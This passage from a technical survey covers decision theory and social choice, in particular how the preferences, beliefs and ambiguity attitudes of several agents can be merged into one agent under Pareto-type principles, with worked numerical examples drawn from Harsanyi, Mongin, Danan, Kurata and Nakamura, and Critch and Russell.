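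We can't write the merged agent's utility as a constant plus a weighted sum of one function for each person. The plain suburban flat is worth 0 to everyone, so the constant must be 0. The plain central flat fixes Nora's weight at 1, and the garden flat fixes Sam's weight at 1. The club flat then gets 1 from Nora and at most 1 from Sam, even if we use the function that gives jazz the highest value. The total is at most 2, but the merged agent gives the club flat 4.

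The extra value comes from the difference s − t, which is 2 for the club flat and 0 for every other flat. This difference isolates the one thing Sam is undecided about, and Pareto indifference allows the merged agent to give it any weight. The result can be bad for Sam. For example, the merged agent might choose between two coin flips, the first between the garden flat and the plain central flat, and the second between the club flat and the plain suburban flat. Nora is indifferent. Sam prefers the first flip, because s assigns 0.5 to both flips, while t assigns 0.5 to the first and −0.5 to the second. The merged agent values the first at 1 and the second at 2, so it picks the second. Pareto preference rules out this choice.

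### Weights that grow without limit

The technical condition in the first part of the theorem is that the set of all weighted sums is closed, meaning that it contains its limits. Danan and colleagues give an example in which the set isn't closed. In it, the second member has infinitely many functions, one for each pair of numbers a and b with a² + b² ≤ 1.

| Outcome | Merged agent | Member 1 | Member 2 |
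|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| y | −1 | 1 | a |
| z | 1 | 0 | b |
| w | −1 | 0 | −1 − a − b |

When a = −1 and b = 0, the second member's function is the exact opposite of the first member's. If instead b = 0.1 and a ≈ −0.995, and the members get weights of 9 and 10, the two functions nearly cancel, leaving a weighted sum of roughly (1, −0.95, 1, −1.05). With b = 0.01 and weights of 99 and 100, the sum is about (1, −0.995, 1, −1.005). As b approaches zero, the sums approach the merged agent's function, but the weights grow without limit, and no finite weights produce it exactly. Matching its value for z requires b to be above zero, which forces a above −1. The values of x and y then add up to more than zero, whereas the merged agent's add up to exactly zero.

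So this merged agent satisfies Pareto preference but has no weighted-sum formula. This can't happen if finitely many functions represent each member, or if, roughly, there is a change in probabilities that all the members would accept even if it were slightly different. Pareto indifference needs neither condition, because flat spaces are always closed. I think this exception matters little, since weighted sums can still come arbitrarily close to the merged agent's function.

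### How decisive the merged agent is

A merged agent can have complete preferences even if none of its members do, and it can have incomplete preferences even if all of its members' preferences are complete. For example, the two agents from Harsanyi's setting value x at (1, 0), y at (0, 1) and z at (0.6, 0.6). If the designer doesn't want to settle their weights exactly, the merged agent can keep every weight on the first agent between 0.4 and 0.6. It then prefers z to both x and y but has no ranking of x and y. If it keeps every possible weight, it ranks two lotteries only when the members are unanimous.

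The weights of several such agents may also constrain one another. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) assume that each individual has complete preferences and that some pairs have complete joint preferences. They also assume that if two coalitions with no members in common both prefer x to y, so does the coalition of all their members. This imposes a condition they call "no arbitrage" on comparisons of utility. For instance, if one unit of Ann's utility counts as much as two of Bob's, and one of Bob's as much as three of Carol's, then one of Ann's must count as much as six of Carol's.

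Incomplete preferences make it harder to tell what a weight means. Suppose the woman choosing between law and philosophy, with her functions u and v, has a partner whose only function is u. A merged agent that maximizes ½u + ½v might give each of them a weight of ½, using u for the partner and v for her. Or it might ignore the partner and average her two functions. Its preferences are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the partner counts.

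If either the merged agent or all the members have complete preferences, we can at least list the weights and the chosen functions separately, and the merged agent combines every weight with every function. Danan and colleagues show that this isn't always possible. In their example, the merged agent's set contains ¾u₁ + ¼s, ¼u₁ + ¾t and the averages of the two, so Nora has three quarters of the weight if the club is a pleasure to Sam and one quarter if it is a nuisance.

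| Flat | ¾u₁ + ¼s | ¼u₁ + ¾t | ¾u₁ + ¼t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, above a jazz club | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Central, plain | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Suburban, with a garden | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Suburban, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column pairs the first set of weights with Sam's other function, and adding it would change the merged agent's preferences. For example, one lottery might give a 40% chance of the club flat and a 60% chance of the garden flat, and another a 60% chance of the plain central flat and a 40% chance of the plain suburban one. The first lottery scores higher in the first two columns, by 0.55 to 0.45 and by 0.25 to 0.15, so the merged agent prefers it. The second scores higher in the last column, by 0.45 to 0.35, so including that column would leave the merged agent unable to rank the two.

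### One rule for every group

These results take the members' preferences as fixed. A designer might instead want a rule that works for any members, as in Mongin's version of Harsanyi's theorem. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, studied rules that take any list of utility sets and return a set for the merged agent. They required Pareto preference and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second condition means that the values the merged agent's functions give to two options may depend only on the values the members' functions give to those two.

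Under these conditions, the weights do not depend on the functions. The same set of weight lists applies to every group, and the merged agent combines each list with every possible choice of one function from each member's set. If the rule must also return a single function whenever each member has only one, the set contains only one list of weights.

The drawback is that the merged agent can no longer complete a member's incomplete preferences. It has a single function only if every member with nonzero weight has a single function. For Nora and Sam with weights of ½ each, the value of the club flat now ranges from 0 to 1, while the garden flat and the plain central flat stay at ½, so the merged agent can't rank the club flat against either of them. This is odd in the case of the garden flat, because both members can rank the two. Nora prefers the club flat and Sam prefers the garden flat.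 The merged agent can't rank them because Sam's functions differ over how much he prefers the garden flat.

*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) proves an impossibility theorem about rules for merging agents with incomplete preferences. If a rule satisfies Pareto indifference and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and always gives the merged agent complete preferences that obey the independence axiom for lotteries, then the merged agent is indifferent between all options, whatever its members prefer.

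The short proof uses two consequences of the assumptions. The merged agent's ranking of two options depends only on the range of utility differences between them in each member's set, and narrowing those ranges preserves any judgment that one option is at least as good as the other. Of the two plain flats, the central one is better by exactly 1 for Nora and by exactly 0 for Sam. If Nora were much less sure, so that her difference ran from −1 to 1, swapping the two flats would leave every range unchanged, and an agent with complete preferences would have to be indifferent. Narrowing Nora's range back to 1 preserves that indifference, so the merged agent is indifferent between the flats even though Nora prefers the central one and Sam doesn't mind. The same reasoning works for any two options.

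One way out is to let other options affect how two options are ranked. A designer who picks one function from each member's set and adds them up gets complete preferences that obey independence, but this rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Danan keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives and considers giving up either completeness or independence. Without completeness, the merged agent has a set of weighted sums and ranks options only when all the sums agree. Without independence, it can value each option at the lowest weighted sum that any permitted weights and functions give it. The second rule always produces a ranking, but it treats gambles strangely. For the woman choosing a career, it assigns 0 to law, 0 to philosophy and 0.5 to a coin flip between them, whereas independence requires the flip to be exactly as good as either.

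Danan also combines the two. The merged agent compares options by the set of sums and, if the sums disagree, by the lowest one. He writes that this retains all the axioms, "albeit not simultaneously".

### Respecting reserved judgment

Pareto preference does not constrain the merged agent's choice when even one member can't rank the options. Suppose the merged agent maximizes ½u₁ + ½s, and compare the plain central flat with a lottery that gives a 90% chance of the club flat and a 10% chance of the plain suburban one. Nora prefers the plain central flat, which has utility 1 for her, to the lottery, which has expected utility 0.9. Sam cannot rank the two, because the lottery is worth 0.9 under s and −0.9 under t, while the plain central flat is worth 0 under both. The merged agent values the lottery at 0.9 and the plain central flat at 0.5, so it chooses the lottery. This choice is consistent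 with Pareto preference even though Nora opposes it and Sam does not favor it.

Kurata and Nakamura point out that the members do agree about something here, since neither finds the lottery at least as good as the flat. Under their Pareto* principle, if no member finds l at least as good as l′, the merged agent must not find it so either. When everyone has complete preferences, this only requires the merged agent to share unanimous strict preferences. With incomplete preferences, it also applies when members cannot compare the two options.

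Their theorem assumes a no-conflict pair, which is a pair of outcomes where every function of every member ranks the same one strictly above the other. Nora and Sam's four flats contain no such pair. Adding a fifth flat, a central one with a garden, would create one, because u₁, s and t all rank it above the plain suburban flat. Given a no-conflict pair, Pareto* holds if and only if, however we choose one function from each member, U₀ contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions. No weight may be negative, and at least one must be positive.

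This reverses the direction of the earlier result. Under Pareto preference, every function of the merged agent must come from some combination of the members' functions, but the merged agent may leave out any number of combinations. Pareto* requires it to include them all.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose no member finds l at least as good as l′. Then each member has some function that gives l′ the higher expected utility. U₀ contains a weighted sum of these functions, which also gives l′ the higher expected utility, so the merged agent doesn't find l at least as good as l′.

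For the other half, suppose U₀ contains no weighted sum of some combination. A hyperplane separates the sums of that combination from the merged agent's functions, and its coefficients assign a number to each outcome. Kurata and Nakamura shift and rescale these numbers until they are positive and add up to 1, to form a lottery. Every function in the combination ranks this lottery above the one that gives all outcomes equal chances, and no function in U₀ does. So no member finds the equal-chances lottery at least as good as the constructed one, but the merged agent does, which violates Pareto*. The no-conflict pair ensures that the functions in a combination can't cancel one another out.

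The principle matters most when the members are undecided in the same way. Suppose two friends are jointly advising someone on whether to go into law or philosophy. Both friends have the functions u and v, and neither can rank the two careers. Pareto preference still allows the merged agent to maximize u alone and recommend law every time. Pareto* forbids this, because neither friend finds law at least as good as philosophy. More generally, Kurata and Nakamura show that any function that all the members share must also belong to the merged agent, up to scale and zero point. If all the members have the same set of functions, Pareto preference and Pareto* together require the merged agent to have that set too.

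However, the theorem allows some of the weights to be zero, so a merged agent that maximizes u₁ and ignores Sam satisfies both principles. McCarthy and colleagues use a condition that excludes such agents. In its simplest form, it requires that the merged agent not rank two options if one member can't rank them and all the others are indifferent between them. Nora is indifferent between the club flat and the plain central one, and Sam can't rank them, so this condition rules out any merged agent with complete preferences.

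Kurata and Nakamura also consider a much weaker requirement, Non-Reversal. If every member strictly prefers l to l′, the merged agent must not find l′ at least as good as l, though it may decline to rank them. Given a no-conflict pair and a suitable choice of functions to represent the preferences, Non-Reversal holds if and only if at least one function in U₀ is a weighted sum of at least one combination. The other functions in U₀ can be anything.

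### Deciding or staying silent

A designer who wants a merged agent that always has a preference must settle questions the members left open, and will sometimes override the members, as with the 90% chance of the club flat. If the designer instead accepts Pareto* and gives every member some weight, the merged agent will usually have gaps in its preferences and need a further rule for choosing between unranked options. Respect for what the members left open seems to favour the second design, but in one case that respect goes too far.

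Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, imagines twins, Cat and Dana. In the first outcome, Cat is a great philosopher and Dana a great artist, and both have asthma. In the second, they have swapped careers and neither has asthma. If a great philosopher's life and a great artist's life are not comparable, and asthma is too small a matter to change that, the second outcome is not better for either twin. Nebel nevertheless thinks it is better overall, because swapping the careers alone makes no difference from an impartial point of view, and curing the asthma then makes things better for both.

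Nebel uses the case to argue against the view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, but the case also counts against Pareto*. If each twin's preferences follow her own welfare, neither finds the second outcome at least as good as the first, so Pareto* forbids the merged agent to prefer it.

A numerical example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose one standard gives a philosopher's life 1.1 and an artist's 0.1, a second standard reverses those values, and asthma subtracts 0.1 under both. If we judge both twins by the same standard, the second outcome is worth 1.2 and the first only 1, whichever standard we use. But Pareto* requires the merged agent to consider every combination of standards, including the one that judges Cat by the first and Dana by the second, which makes the first outcome worth 2 and the second 0.2. An impartial designer has good reason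 to discard that combination, since nothing about the twins justifies judging them by different standards. One could defend Pareto* by rejecting this kind of impartiality, and that may be the natural reply for agents who merge to pursue their own goals, but a planner concerned with welfare would be giving up something important.

Pareto* also works less well when members' preferences are incomplete because of their beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found that when members have sets of priors, Pareto* usually lets only one member's tastes count.

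With incomplete preferences, a "weighted sum" is a set of sums that vary both in the members' weights and in the utility functions that represent the members. Pareto preference excludes everything outside that set but doesn't determine how many of the sums the merged agent should keep or, if it keeps only one, which one. Danan and colleagues leave open what conditions would allow a merged agent to select from its members' functions while keeping the weights separate from that selection.

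## When the agents disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all agents face the same known probabilities. In most decisions the probabilities aren't known, so agents must use their own, and two agents who each maximize subjective expected utility may disagree about how likely a state is. This disagreement is enough to make Harsanyi's weighted-sum result fail, even if everyone's preferences are complete.

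### A bet that both members want

The two agents in the earlier example value x at (1, 0), y at (0, 1) and z at (0.6, 0.6). Suppose an act yields x in state s and y in the only other state, t. Agent 1 assigns s a probability of 0.8, and agent 2 assigns t a probability of 0.8.

| Option | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects | Equal-weight sum in s | Equal-weight sum in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
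| z for sure | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both members prefer the act, so the Pareto principle requires the merged agent to prefer it too. But a merged agent with equal weights finds z better in both states, so statewise dominance requires it to choose z, whatever probabilities it assigns to s and t.

Unequal weights solve the problem for this pair of options only. With a weight of 0.7 on agent 1 and a probability of 0.8 for s, the merged agent values the act at 0.62 and takes it. A second act gives a 30% chance of x in s, a 70% chance of y in t, and otherwise an outcome worth 0 to both agents. Agent 1 values it at 0.24 and agent 2 at 0.56, so both prefer it to a sure outcome worth 0.22 to each. The merged agent values the second act at only 0.21 in either state, so it prefers the sure outcome. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*,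 give a construction of this kind for any two positive weights.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem about differing beliefs in 1979, and Mongin developed one for Harsanyi's setting in 1995. Suppose that the members satisfy the diversity condition and that everyone, including the merged agent, maximizes subjective expected utility. Then Pareto preference holds only if every member with a positive weight has the same probabilities as the merged agent, so two members whose probabilities differ can't both have positive weight.

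We can see why by applying Harsanyi's theorem to acts that give a lottery in each state. Expected utility is linear in these lotteries, so the merged agent's value for an act f must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each computed with that member's own probabilities:

V₀(f) = a₁ Σₛ p₁(s)u₁(f(s)) + a₂ Σₛ p₂(s)u₂(f(s)), plus a constant.

In state s, agent 1's utility has the weight a₁p₁(s) and agent 2's has the weight a₂p₂(s). If a₁ and a₂ are both ½, these weights are 0.4 and 0.1 in s, and 0.1 and 0.4 in t. An agent that maximizes subjective expected utility has to use the same utility function in every state, so the ratio of the two weights must be the same in every state. Since each agent's probabilities add up to 1, the ratio is constant only if p₁ = p₂ or if a₁ or a₂ is zero.

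A designer can weaken the Pareto principle, so that the merged agent may refuse the bet, or let the weights vary with the state.

### Spurious unanimity

The case for refusing the bet is that the members agree on the act only because they disagree about both probabilities and utilities. With agent 2's probabilities, agent 1 would value the act at 0.2. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this "spurious unanimity" and denies that the group must follow it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

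Danan and colleagues give another example. A country must decide whether to install an expensive defence for its fish stocks. Without it, the fish will die out if the sea warms by 3 degrees or more. The fishing industry expects at least 4 degrees of warming and wants the defence. The technology industry expects 2 degrees, at which the defence would only reduce the catch, but supports the project because it would build the defence. If the fishing industry came to share the technology industry's forecast, it would stop supporting the project.

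People can reasonably trade because they want different things, as a grocer and a customer do. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that differences in belief are more suspect, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs may indicate that somebody is mistaken. They propose to respect a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for every member. The act fails this test. If both members gave s a probability of p, the act would be worth p to one and 1 − p to the other. At least one of these is no more than 0.5, so someone would prefer z.

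### Averaging beliefs and tastes separately

An earlier proposal limits the Pareto principle to acts that depend only on events to which all members assign the same probability. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) proved that under this restricted principle, the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probability distribution is a weighted average of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so a designer could follow mostly one member's tastes and mostly another's forecasts.

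The theorem uses Savage's framework, in which the agents can divide states finely enough to find events whose probabilities they agree on. These events take the place of Harsanyi's lotteries. If both agents give some event a probability of 0.5, an act that gives x if it happens and y if it doesn't is worth 0.5 to each. Both prefer z to this act, so the merged agent must too. The restricted principle doesn't apply to the original bet on s. With equal weights throughout, the merged agent gives s a probability of 0.5 and takes z.

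When beliefs are combined by arithmetic averaging, the result can depend on whether the averaging comes before or after new evidence, which is awkward but perhaps not a flaw. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts on a disease. Alice gives "no outbreak" a probability of 0.9 and "mild" 0.1, while Bob is sure of "severe". They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now sure that it is mild, so averaging their new opinions gives "mild" a probability of ½. Averaging their original opinions and then updating gives it only 1/11. Yang defends the difference, arguing that Alice should be trusted less because she had thought an outbreak unlikely. Other economists have taken the mismatch as a reason to use geometric averages, which avoid it.

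A more damaging objection is that agents may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that the other has. Suppose a fault lies in one of three machines. Agent 1 has ruled out the third and agent 2 has ruled out the first, and each gives the second machine a probability of ½. An act pays both agents 1 unless the fault is in the second machine, in which case it pays nothing. Each agent values the act at 0.5 and prefers it to a sure 0.4. The restricted principle then requires the merged agent to prefer it too, although the agents' combined information implies that the fault is in the second machine and the act will pay nothing. As *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out, a planner who knew the agents' beliefs well enough to apply the principle would also know enough to pool their information.

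*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante 2022), an earlier draft of the same paper, avoids both problems by using events whose probabilities almost any two people would agree on. For example, people with very different but smooth forecasts of tomorrow's temperature will all give a digit many decimal places in a close to even chance of being odd. The paper's Pareto principle covers only sequences of acts that depend on such events. If every member ends up preferring one sequence to another by a margin that doesn't vanish, the merged agent must not end up with the opposite preference.

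This holds if and only if the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights. The condition places no restriction on the merged agent's probabilities, which Pivato and Tchouante count as an advantage. They regard choosing the weights as an ethical problem and choosing the beliefs as an epistemic one, and see no reason why one theorem should solve both.

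The theorem needs a rich set of states, with no probability concentrated on single points, and a pair of lotteries that all members strictly rank in the same order. If s and t are the only states, there are no cases to which the principle applies. Members may hold sets of priors, but their preferences must be complete, so the theorem does not cover Bewley preferences.

### Members who are parties to a bargain

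These weaker principles suit a planner who has authority over the members and reason to think that one of them is wrong. They are harder to defend to members who are deciding whether to merge. Each of our two agents expects 0.8 from the bet and 0.6 from a merged agent that averages their beliefs, so a designer who offers the average asks both to accept a deal they consider worse. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) makes this point about countries or companies that might share control of an AI system. If the shared system isn't attractive enough in each party's own judgment, they may build separate ones and race each other.

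Pointing out that one of the parties must be mistaken does not help much, because both already know that and each thinks the other is wrong. If they can bet with each other privately, they may still make the bet despite the merged agent's refusal.

The answer is stronger if the parties haven't yet shared their evidence. An agent that learns the other has evidence it lacks should revise its own probabilities, and may then no longer want to bet. Critch therefore assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Without that assumption, honouring the bet may just reward whoever happened to have better information.

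Beliefs and tastes are also hard to tell apart. Someone who bets heavily on s may think s likely, or may simply have more use for the winnings in s, and we can't always tell which from preferences between acts alone. Pivato and Tchouante report that Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject averaging beliefs and tastes separately, partly for this reason. Sprumont instead keeps the full Pareto principle and accepts that the merged agent no longer maximizes subjective expected utility.

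### Weights that follow the better predictor

If the parties want the bet honoured, they can agree on a policy, a rule that tells the merged agent what to do after each possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party, by that party's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Critch, and later Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed what such a policy must look like. For some initial weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses the action α that maximizes

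w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, α] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, α].

Here o and a are the observations and actions so far. P₁(o | a) is the probability that party 1 originally gave to those observations, given those actions. E₁[U₁ | o, a, α] is the utility party 1 would now expect if the agent took action α and followed the policy afterwards. The agent evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted the observations.

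In our example, suppose the merged agent starts by giving each agent a weight of ½, observes the state, and then chooses x, y or z. If it observes s, agent 1's weight becomes ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 and agent 2's becomes ½ × 0.2 = 0.1.

| Choice | Value after observing s | Value after observing t |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| z | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent chooses x in s and y in t, which is the bet both parties wanted. It could not do this with fixed weights, because no single pair of weights makes both x and y at least as good as z.

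Critch and Russell prove the corresponding result for two people about to share a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each expects a utility of 27 if they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, compared with 20 from an even split. Neither cares about the cake's colour, which affects the decision only because they disagree about it.

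The proof has two steps. First, the parties can choose between policies at random at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set, and each Pareto-optimal pair maximizes some weighted sum. Second, this sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary gamble in which a coin picks party 1 with probability w₁ or party 2 with probability w₂, and the chosen party's beliefs are true and its utility function counts. An agent solving this imaginary problem updates the coin's probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, which is why the weights change. When the parties have the same beliefs, observations don't change these probabilities, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

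The weights can change drastically. If agent 1 gives each of three independent observations a probability of 0.8, agent 2 gives each a probability of 0.2, and all three occur, weights that started equal end up at 64 to 1 in agent 1's favor. Agent 2 then has little reason to stay. Even in the one-step example, the party that loses the bet gets 0 when the merged agent could still give both parties 0.6. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. This seems to me the scheme's most serious weakness when one party could later undo the merger.

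The formula also doesn't set the initial weights, so the parties have to bargain over them. In our example, any initial weight on agent 1 between 3/11 and 8/11 produces the bet, and a policy that ignores agent 2 also passes the test. The parties may have better alternatives outside the merger, and they may gain by misreporting their beliefs. Critch lists both as open problems.

The resulting agent maximizes a weighted sum after every observation, but the weights depend on what it observes. Before observing anything, it ranks both x for sure and y for sure below z, but it would choose an act that always yields either x or y rather than z, so it violates statewise dominance. One can describe it as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer only by including the imaginary coin among the things it is uncertain about.

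### Sets of priors and the need for a shared one

Agents that are less sure of their probabilities are less eager to bet. Suppose all agents, including the merged one, have Bewley preferences, so each ranks two acts only when all its priors agree on the ranking. If agent 1's probabilities for s run from 0.4 to 0.8, it values the act that gives x in s at between 0.4 and 0.8 and cannot rank that act against z, so the unanimous preference that caused the problem disappears.

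Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Social Decisions*, studied this case. As Kurata and Nakamura restate their theorem, if there are finitely many states and the diversity condition holds, then Pareto preference holds if and only if two things are true:

- The merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive one.
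- Every prior in the merged agent's set belongs to the set of every member with a positive weight.

If agent 2's probabilities for s run from 0.2 to 0.5, the two sets overlap between 0.4 and 0.5. The merged agent can keep that whole range, or it can adopt a single value such as 0.45 and have complete preferences. If the ranges are 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4, the agents have no prior in common, so at least one of them must have zero weight. If an agent with positive weight has a single prior, the merged agent must have that prior too.

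The merged agent can't use a prior that a member rejects. Suppose one of the merged agent's priors gives state s a probability of 0.3, while the lowest probability in agent 1's set is 0.4. By the diversity condition, there is a prize that matters only to agent 1. Agent 1 prefers winning the prize in state s to a lottery with a 35% chance of it, and the other members are indifferent. But the lottery is better under the merged agent's prior of 0.3, so the merged agent does not share agent 1's preference.

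The same condition appears in the theory of speculative trade. When traders have sets of priors and there is no risk to the group as a whole, allocations without betting are Pareto-optimal if and only if all the traders share at least one prior.

For members whose sets of priors don't overlap, Danan and colleagues weaken the Pareto principle, much as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed earlier. Their common-taste Pareto principle applies only to acts whose possible outcomes, and lotteries over them, all members rank alike. The diversity condition is replaced by the assumption that all members rank at least one pair of outcomes strictly the same way. Under this assumption, the principle holds if and only if the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, as before, and each of its priors is a weighted average of priors that the members hold.

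If one member's probabilities for s range from 0.6 to 0.8 and the other's from 0.2 to 0.4, the merged agent may use any closed interval between 0.2 and 0.8. It can't go below 0.2 because both members find winning an agreed prize in s at least as good as a 20% chance of that prize, so the merged agent must too. It may use 0.5 alone, even though that lies outside both members' ranges.

### Reserved judgment about beliefs

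The common-taste principle also lets the merged agent discard most of the members' uncertainty. If every member's probabilities for an event range from 0.2 to 0.8, the merged agent may still adopt 0.8 alone. Pareto*, the principle that the merged agent must not find one option at least as good as another if no member does, would prevent this. Pareto* worked fairly well for lotteries with known probabilities, but it fails badly with sets of priors.

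Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, who compare a reform with the status quo. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both think that the first state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann expects 10 from the reform if that probability is 0.8, and Bob expects 10 if it is 0.2, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under Pareto*, the merged agent must not find it at least as good either. But with equal weights the reform is worth −20 in each state, so the merged agent clearly prefers the status quo.

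Unanimity can be spurious even if the members have identical sets of priors, because each can rely on a different prior from the set. Under the diversity condition, Pareto* allows more than one member to have positive weight only if each of those members has just one prior and they all share it. The merged agent's set must then include that prior. Otherwise only one member's tastes count, and the merged agent's set must include all of that member's priors. In either case, adding ordinary Pareto preference means the merged agent's set can contain no other priors.

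The impossibility disappears if we limit Pareto* to acts on which the members' tastes agree. If everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way, this weaker principle holds if and only if two conditions are met. The merged agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and for any choice of one prior from each member's set, the merged agent's set must contain a weighted average of the chosen priors. For example, if Ann's probabilities for an event range from 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.3, the merged agent needs a prior between 0.3 and 0.6 to cover the choice of 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob. A single prior of 0.45 is enough, because it lies between Ann's prior and Bob's whichever ones we choose.

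If both members have the probability range 0.2 to 0.8, the merged agent can't have a single prior. We could pick 0.2 from each member or 0.8 from each, so its range must include both. Together, the two common-taste principles require the merged agent to adopt exactly the range the members share, which seems right. So when members are undecided in the same way, the merged agent can't have complete preferences unless we give up at least one of the principles.

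### Degrees of plausibility

A Bewley agent treats a probability as either possible or not, with nothing in between. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, a paper that first appeared in August 2025, allows for degrees. In the variational Bewley model, an agent finds f at least as good as g if and only if, for every probability distribution p,

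Σₛ p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σₛ p(s)u(g(s)).

The number c(p) is zero for the distributions the agent finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones, which the agent can more easily disregard when they count against an option. If c takes only the values zero and infinity, the preferences reduce to Bewley preferences.

Suppose everyone, including the merged agent, has preferences of this kind with unbounded utilities, there are finitely many states, and the diversity condition holds. Nakamura proves that Pareto preference then requires the merged utility function to be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with weights αᵢ, and the merged c₀ to satisfy c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every member i and every p. Since c₀ must be zero at some p, every member with a positive weight must find that p most plausible, not just somewhat plausible.

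Slight differences between agents can therefore exclude one of them. Let p be the probability of s, and let c₁(p) = (p − 0.5)² and c₂(p) = (p − 0.51)². These agents agree about almost everything, and neither rules out any probability. Suppose a small bet changes agent 2's expected utility by 0.01 × (p − 0.505) and agent 1's by the opposite amount. Each agent's change in expected utility plus its own c(p) is at least 0.000025 for every p, so both still accept if we subtract 0.00001 from each agent's utility in both states. An equal-weight merged agent must refuse, because the rest of the bet cancels out in both states, leaving only a loss under its most plausible distribution.

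If the stakes were a hundred times higher, neither agent would accept the bet, because less plausible distributions would then count against it. When the stakes are small enough, only the most plausible distributions matter, and any disagreement about those is enough for both agents to accept some bet.

Nakamura's condition is necessary, but a merged agent can meet it and still violate Pareto preference unless either that agent or all the members have ordinary Bewley preferences. One may also doubt whether a merged agent should have variational preferences, since these can violate both transitivity and independence. Requiring the merged agent to satisfy either axiom makes it a Bewley agent, but the excluded member is still excluded, because the merged agent's priors must then come from those that all members with positive weights find most plausible.

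Restricting the Pareto principle to common tastes helps less here than it did for Bewley preferences. The size of c depends on the scale of the agent's utility function, so a designer must decide how to compare utilities before combining beliefs. Nakamura leaves open whether some other reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would let all the members count.

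## Agents averse to ambiguity

An agent with Bewley preferences and many priors often can't rank the acts it has to choose between. Many people in that position do rank them, and they favour options whose probabilities they know. These people have complete preferences, but if their tastes differ, then even when they all hold the same beliefs, no merged agent can give weight to more than one of them and satisfy both the Pareto principle and statewise dominance.

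### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball and win a prize if it is a colour you bet on. Most people bet on red when the choice is between red and black, but on "black or yellow" when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

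No single probability distribution fits both choices. Betting on red suggests that red is more likely than black, but betting on "black or yellow" suggests the opposite, since yellow wins either way. Both popular bets have a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

Someone with these preferences may also be indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, yet prefer to let a fair coin pick between the two colours, because the chance of winning is then exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. A mixture of bets that protects an agent in this way is called a hedge. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who published the best-known theory of such preferences in 1989, defined an agent as ambiguity averse if, whenever it is indifferent between two acts, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. Under independence the mixture would have to be exactly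 as good, and an agent for whom this always holds is ambiguity neutral.

### Four cautious rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set of priors C, as a Bewley agent does, but it values each act at the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s)u(f(s)).

This produces a complete ranking, because every act gets a number. Suppose the probability of black in Ellsberg's urn ranges from 0 to 2/3 and winning is worth 1. Then the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, while the bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 and the bet on "black or yellow" 2/3. Most people choose the higher-valued bet in each pair.

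Three other rules are common in this literature.

- Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with a capacity, which gives every event a number between 0 and 1 and never gives a larger event a smaller number. The numbers for an event and its complement need not add up to 1. If an act has only two outcomes, the better one gets the capacity of the event that produces it as its weight, and the worse one gets the rest.
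- Variational preferences value an act at the lowest sum of its expected utility under p and a number c(p), over all distributions p, where c(p) measures how implausible p is, as in Nakamura's model.
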